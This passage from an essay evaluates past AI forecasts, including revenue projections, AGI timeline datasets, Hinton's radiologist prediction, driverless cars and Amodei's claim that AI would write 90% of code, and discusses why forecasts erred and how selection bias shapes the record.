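| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Cotra | Three companies, end of 2026 | $110 billion | $100 billion by July, without xAI |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open |

Every revenue forecast that has resolved was too low. Even AI 2027, which was too fast on most measures, predicted little more than half of the leading company's actual revenue in September 2026. One of Cotra's figures seems to be wrong. She called $110 billion roughly a fivefold rise, in line with her best guess for the previous year, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold rise would have given about $150 billion.

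Some forecasters had not underestimated progress. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted very fast progress, Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged in June that revenue was well behind this, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and up to $20 billion for Anthropic. The two companies' combined revenue more than doubled between those reports and July, so the verdict was soon out of date.

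Forecasters could have partly foreseen the change in 2026 by looking at each company's trend separately. In February, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. As in 2025, a forecaster who applied one growth rate to the total would have missed how much the faster-growing company would add.

### Todd's account of his own errors

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, with company leaders the main exception. Of the five formal forecasts of his own that he could assess, three were within his interval and two were much too slow. For example, he had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026.

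Few forecasters explain, as Todd does, how they arrived at numbers that turned out to be wrong. One cause of his errors was that in early 2025 he habitually set forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. If the faster trend holds, the error from this method grows with time, even though *a*, measured from the slow trend, stays at 0.5. With doubling times of four and seven months, a forecast halfway between the trends on the log scale is too low by a factor of about two after 18 months and nearly four after three years.

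Forecasting the midpoint between the two trends was still a reasonable hedge, because the forecast would have been too high by the same factor if the old trend had returned. Its weakness was giving only the midpoint, which matches neither trend. A forecaster could instead give each trend a probability, then move quickly to one of them as new results arrive. Todd says he had changed his approach by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

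He also read percentage scores on a linear scale, and so underestimated later gains. A logit scale would have helped him eventually, but not straight away. On FrontierMath, the logit trend through the first two scores was far too high at the end of 2025 and came close to the actual score only nine months later. It is hard to estimate a slope from two scores, even on the right scale.

Todd's broader claim fits some of the evidence better than the rest. The median AI Digest respondent was about right on benchmarks in 2025 but too high on SWE-bench Verified. Cotra was too high on nearly all the benchmarks. Reality has moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, its authors estimate, and Todd himself cites that figure as a sign of the scenario's accuracy. Forecasters expected public concern to change more than it did. Most correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or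 employment, and Todd agrees that it has not.

Much of the difference comes from who was forecasting and when. AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than most experts do, and they predicted scores for 2025. Todd's strongest cases are forecasts that panelists and researchers made for 2026 or later, especially in mathematics. Progress seems to have sped up again in that period, according to METR's study of Anthropic. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was still predicting close to the old seven-month doubling. An unexpected acceleration would make many of these forecasts too low at once, so the number of low forecasts supports his claim less than it seems to. Revenue is the strongest evidence for his claim, because even the people who expected the fastest progress guessed too low in both years.

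## Predictions that came too early

Forecasts of AI revenue were too low two years in a row, but many of the best-known public predictions about AI were too optimistic, and the dates they gave passed without the predicted events happening.

### Human-level AI, about twenty years away

The standard study of such dates is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It uses 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance or, for a survey, the median expert's answer. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

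The predicted dates for human-level AI were commonly fifty years apart, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no visible benefit. They also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive around the end of their own lives, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

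The comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded how people had justified their predictions, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, this time by field.

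| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so the difference doesn't establish that AGI researchers know more.

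AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few missing predictions, reducing the 95 entries to 65. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people writing before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

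A habit of predicting human-level AI in "twenty years" can produce dates that are too early or too late. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, a twenty-year prediction made in 1970 was 45 years too early, one made in 2012 was three years too early, and one made in 2025 was ten years too late. The 15 failed predictions in the database could only have been too early, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012.

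### Hinton on radiologists

Predictions about narrower events are easier to grade, and we can ask which step went wrong. A capability error is a misjudgment of what AI will be able to do. A deployment error is a misjudgment of how soon people will use it, or what will happen when they do. Forecasters often skip the step between the two, which is getting from doing well on a test to working reliably in ordinary conditions.

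In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Most retellings omit that he then said it might be ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already (slightly paraphrased in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*).

The advice was bad. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* adds that the Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, and radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty.

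However, headcount tests the advice, not the prediction. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the two. Hinton was an expert on whether a machine could read an image, but whether to train doctors depended on much else. The narrower prediction also came too early, which was an error about capability. Gans takes the reasons from an article by Deena Mousa. Most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover part of a day's work. For many conditions, there are too few well-labelled images to train a reliable model.

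Deployment then added further delays. Developers who retrain an approved model must get it approved again. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty system could harm many patients. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

Hinton gave his own explanation in the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026). He had not expected that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also modelled the whole profession on a former student who disliked people and had found a job that involved only reading scans. In *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors avoided this mistake by going through what radiologists do. They concluded that humans would keep five roles in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overruling the machine.

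Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he puts his error at about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to about 2031. The new date is also a forecast, so it can't be used to measure the old one's error.

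### Driverless cars, and AI smarter than anyone

Carmakers made similar promises about driving. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes Carlos Ghosn of Nissan and Mark Fields of Ford, who both expected driverless cars by about 2020. By 2025 Waymo's cars could drive themselves in the places where the company operated, but driverless cars still provided well under 1% of American ride-hailing trips. Companies had failed to expand from some roads to most roads and to build the fleets needed for widespread use. How late the predictions were depends on their wording. A prediction that some company would sell driverless rides came true at most a few years late, but driverless cars are still not commonplace.

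AI Forecast Ledger records Elon Musk as predicting AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and marks the prediction as missed. It could have come true without any action by regulators or customers, so the error was in forecasting capabilities. At the end of 2025, leading systems still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld.

"Smarter" has no agreed test, though, so the size of Musk's error depends on the test a grader picks. OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so he may have been less than a year early if judged on mathematics alone. AI may be years behind people at folding laundry or wiring a house.

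### Amodei on 90% of code

Dario Amodei made the prediction with the best data. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions.

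He didn't say whose code he meant, but the question was about jobs, which suggests the whole industry. If so, he missed by a wide margin. More than six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the production estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than three for the prediction to be right.

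A more generous reading applies the prediction only to Anthropic. Amodei said in October 2025 that it was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this by saying it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated instead that AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code that engineers have accepted into the shared codebase) on a minority of teams and nearer 50% across the company. Counting scripts that people ran once and threw away would have raised the share, but few people would understand the claim that way.

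Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus gives a figure of over 90% for September 2026. If the two figures are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke.

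Nobody has a matching date for the industry, but we can estimate one. On the logit scale, going from 50% in October 2025 to 90% in September 2026 is a rise of 2.2 in eleven months, or 0.2 a month. An industry that started at 20% to 25% in October 2025 and rose at that rate would reach 90% between about February and April 2027. This estimate is probably early, because most companies are likely to adopt AI more slowly than one that makes it.

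| Whose code | AI's share in autumn 2025 | 90% reached | Delay after September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | By October 2025 | A month at most |
| All of Anthropic | About 50% | May to September 2026 | 8 to 12 months |
| The whole industry | 20% to 25% of production code | February to April 2027, at Anthropic's pace | 17 to 19 months, probably more |

Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that by January Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Three months earlier, he had told NPR that Claude Code wrote most of the code, but declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

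Montoro also points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution. Anthropic reported in an earlier article that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the prospectus puts the figure for the third quarter at more than 45 times. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the company changed what it counts. If it changed what it counts, the 80% and 90% figures may not measure the same thing.

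At Anthropic, the prediction came about a year too early because Claude was not yet reliable enough. Slow adoption is a poor explanation, since the company was keen to use its own product. Claude's success rate on employees' most open-ended coding tasks rose from about 26% in late 2025 to 76% by May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. Many employees also thought that its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. In the rest of the industry, slow adoption added to the delay. Engineers interviewed in October 2025 described untangling AI-generated code that colleagues had handed them, and one found AI best for small tools that he would use once and throw away.

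Amodei's forecast was still better than assuming no change. If Claude's share was about 3% when he spoke and 50% at the deadline, *a* is about 1.6 on the logit scale, which is an overshoot but below the limit of 2. Redwood Research's revised estimate, 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, was probably a little early too.

Redwood Research guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Anthropic agrees that lines of code overstate the productivity gain.

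### Do experts underestimate capability and overestimate deployment?

Several results fit this common summary of the record. Researchers' forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems were decades too late, whereas Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs was years too early. The Metaculus tournament had a similar split between benchmark questions and other questions.

But there are clear exceptions for both capability and deployment. Musk overestimated capability, as did the researchers who expected robots to fold laundry by 2022. AI 2027 predicted a higher SWE-bench score for mid-2025 than models achieved. AI revenue, a measure of deployment, exceeded even the highest forecasts whose dates have passed. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

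The obstacles to each kind of use explain how quickly AI is adopted better than a general rule does. A company can subscribe to a coding assistant in an afternoon, but a hospital needs an approved device, an insurer and a doctor who will take responsibility for the result. Revenue can therefore grow about as fast as the models improve, while changes in hospital staffing have to wait for regulators, insurers and doctors.

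Forecasters also err when they ignore the extra demand that lower prices create. Hinton's forecast that radiologists would become redundant was too early because he forgot that cheaper readings would mean more scans. Forecasters who make the same mistake about AI itself, by assuming that customers will buy a fixed amount as it gets cheaper, will predict too little revenue.

### Which predictions people remember

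Keenable's list includes only failed predictions, 29 in total and one per person. AI Forecast Ledger also includes successes, but it logs the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions and marked one as correct, the prediction that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Even if those five were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 72%.

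An invented example shows how strongly selection can distort the record. Suppose that out of 100 predictions, 20 are much too early, 20 much too late and 60 about right. If journalists later quote half of the early ones and a tenth of the rest, readers will see 18 predictions, 10 of them much too early. An error found in a fifth of all predictions will then appear in more than half of those that readers see.

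The data on human-level AI offer some direct evidence of this. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a clear difference. It attributes the gap to people with exciting things to say being more likely to make public statements. The few public predictions from before 1980 were far too early, but Donald Michie's survey in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted a survey like this as one prediction, and a commenter on Armstrong's first post about the data, *AI timeline predictions*, objected that this discarded valuable information.

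Predictions also lose their qualifications when people retell them. Keenable acknowledges that Alan Turing's forecast depended on computers having enough memory, that Marvin Minsky disputed the magazine quotation attributed to him, and that Shane Legg had given the date he thought most likely, not a promise. All three predictions are still on the list. Even Hinton, in the 2026 interview, recalled a stronger claim than the one he had made. He remembered saying that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, but his original prediction was that deep learning would do better than them.

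### Motive

Company leaders benefit from predicting early dates, which attract investors, customers and staff. Redwood Research argues that Amodei had an incentive to make progress look fast and his own prediction look right. His later claim that the prediction was "absolutely true" troubled it more than the original error. It asked Anthropic to publish the share of its code written by AI in a formal document and to explain how it measured that share. A year later, Anthropic published the figure in a share prospectus without defining it.

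Commercial motive doesn't seem to be the main cause of these errors. If it were, leaders' forecasts should be far worse than other people's, and Todd's review of the past 18 months doesn't support that. He found that leaders were only slightly too early, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Amodei's prediction for Anthropic is at or near the slow end of that range. Todd's rule comes from a short period of fast progress, and it would not have helped with the driverless cars. Hinton's wrong picture of the job is enough to explain his error without a commercial motive.

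### What a fair sample would need

A fair test would start by choosing the people before anyone checked how their predictions had turned out. It might include every head of a leading AI company and every author of a highly cited paper in a given year. Researchers would then collect all their dated predictions, including dull ones and predictions that AI would not do something by a certain date. They would record each prediction in its original wording, with any probability or condition, and graders would judge it by a rule they had fixed in advance. A prediction that one person repeated would count once, so that the most talkative people didn't dominate the result.

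Graders would also need to record capability, reliability and deployment separately, and to count predictions that are still open. If they leave those out, the early results will consist mostly of predictions with short deadlines, which bold forecasters are more likely to make. A Redwood Research writer worries that leaders will stop giving dates if critics punish every miss, and so promised to praise executives who make specific short-term predictions.

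Amodei's talk included three predictions. His prediction that AI would write 90% of code failed under both main interpretations. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code after twelve months. Graders could not score that statement because he gave no probability, but it had not come true even at Anthropic by March 2026. Finally, he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, a prediction that remains open until 2029.
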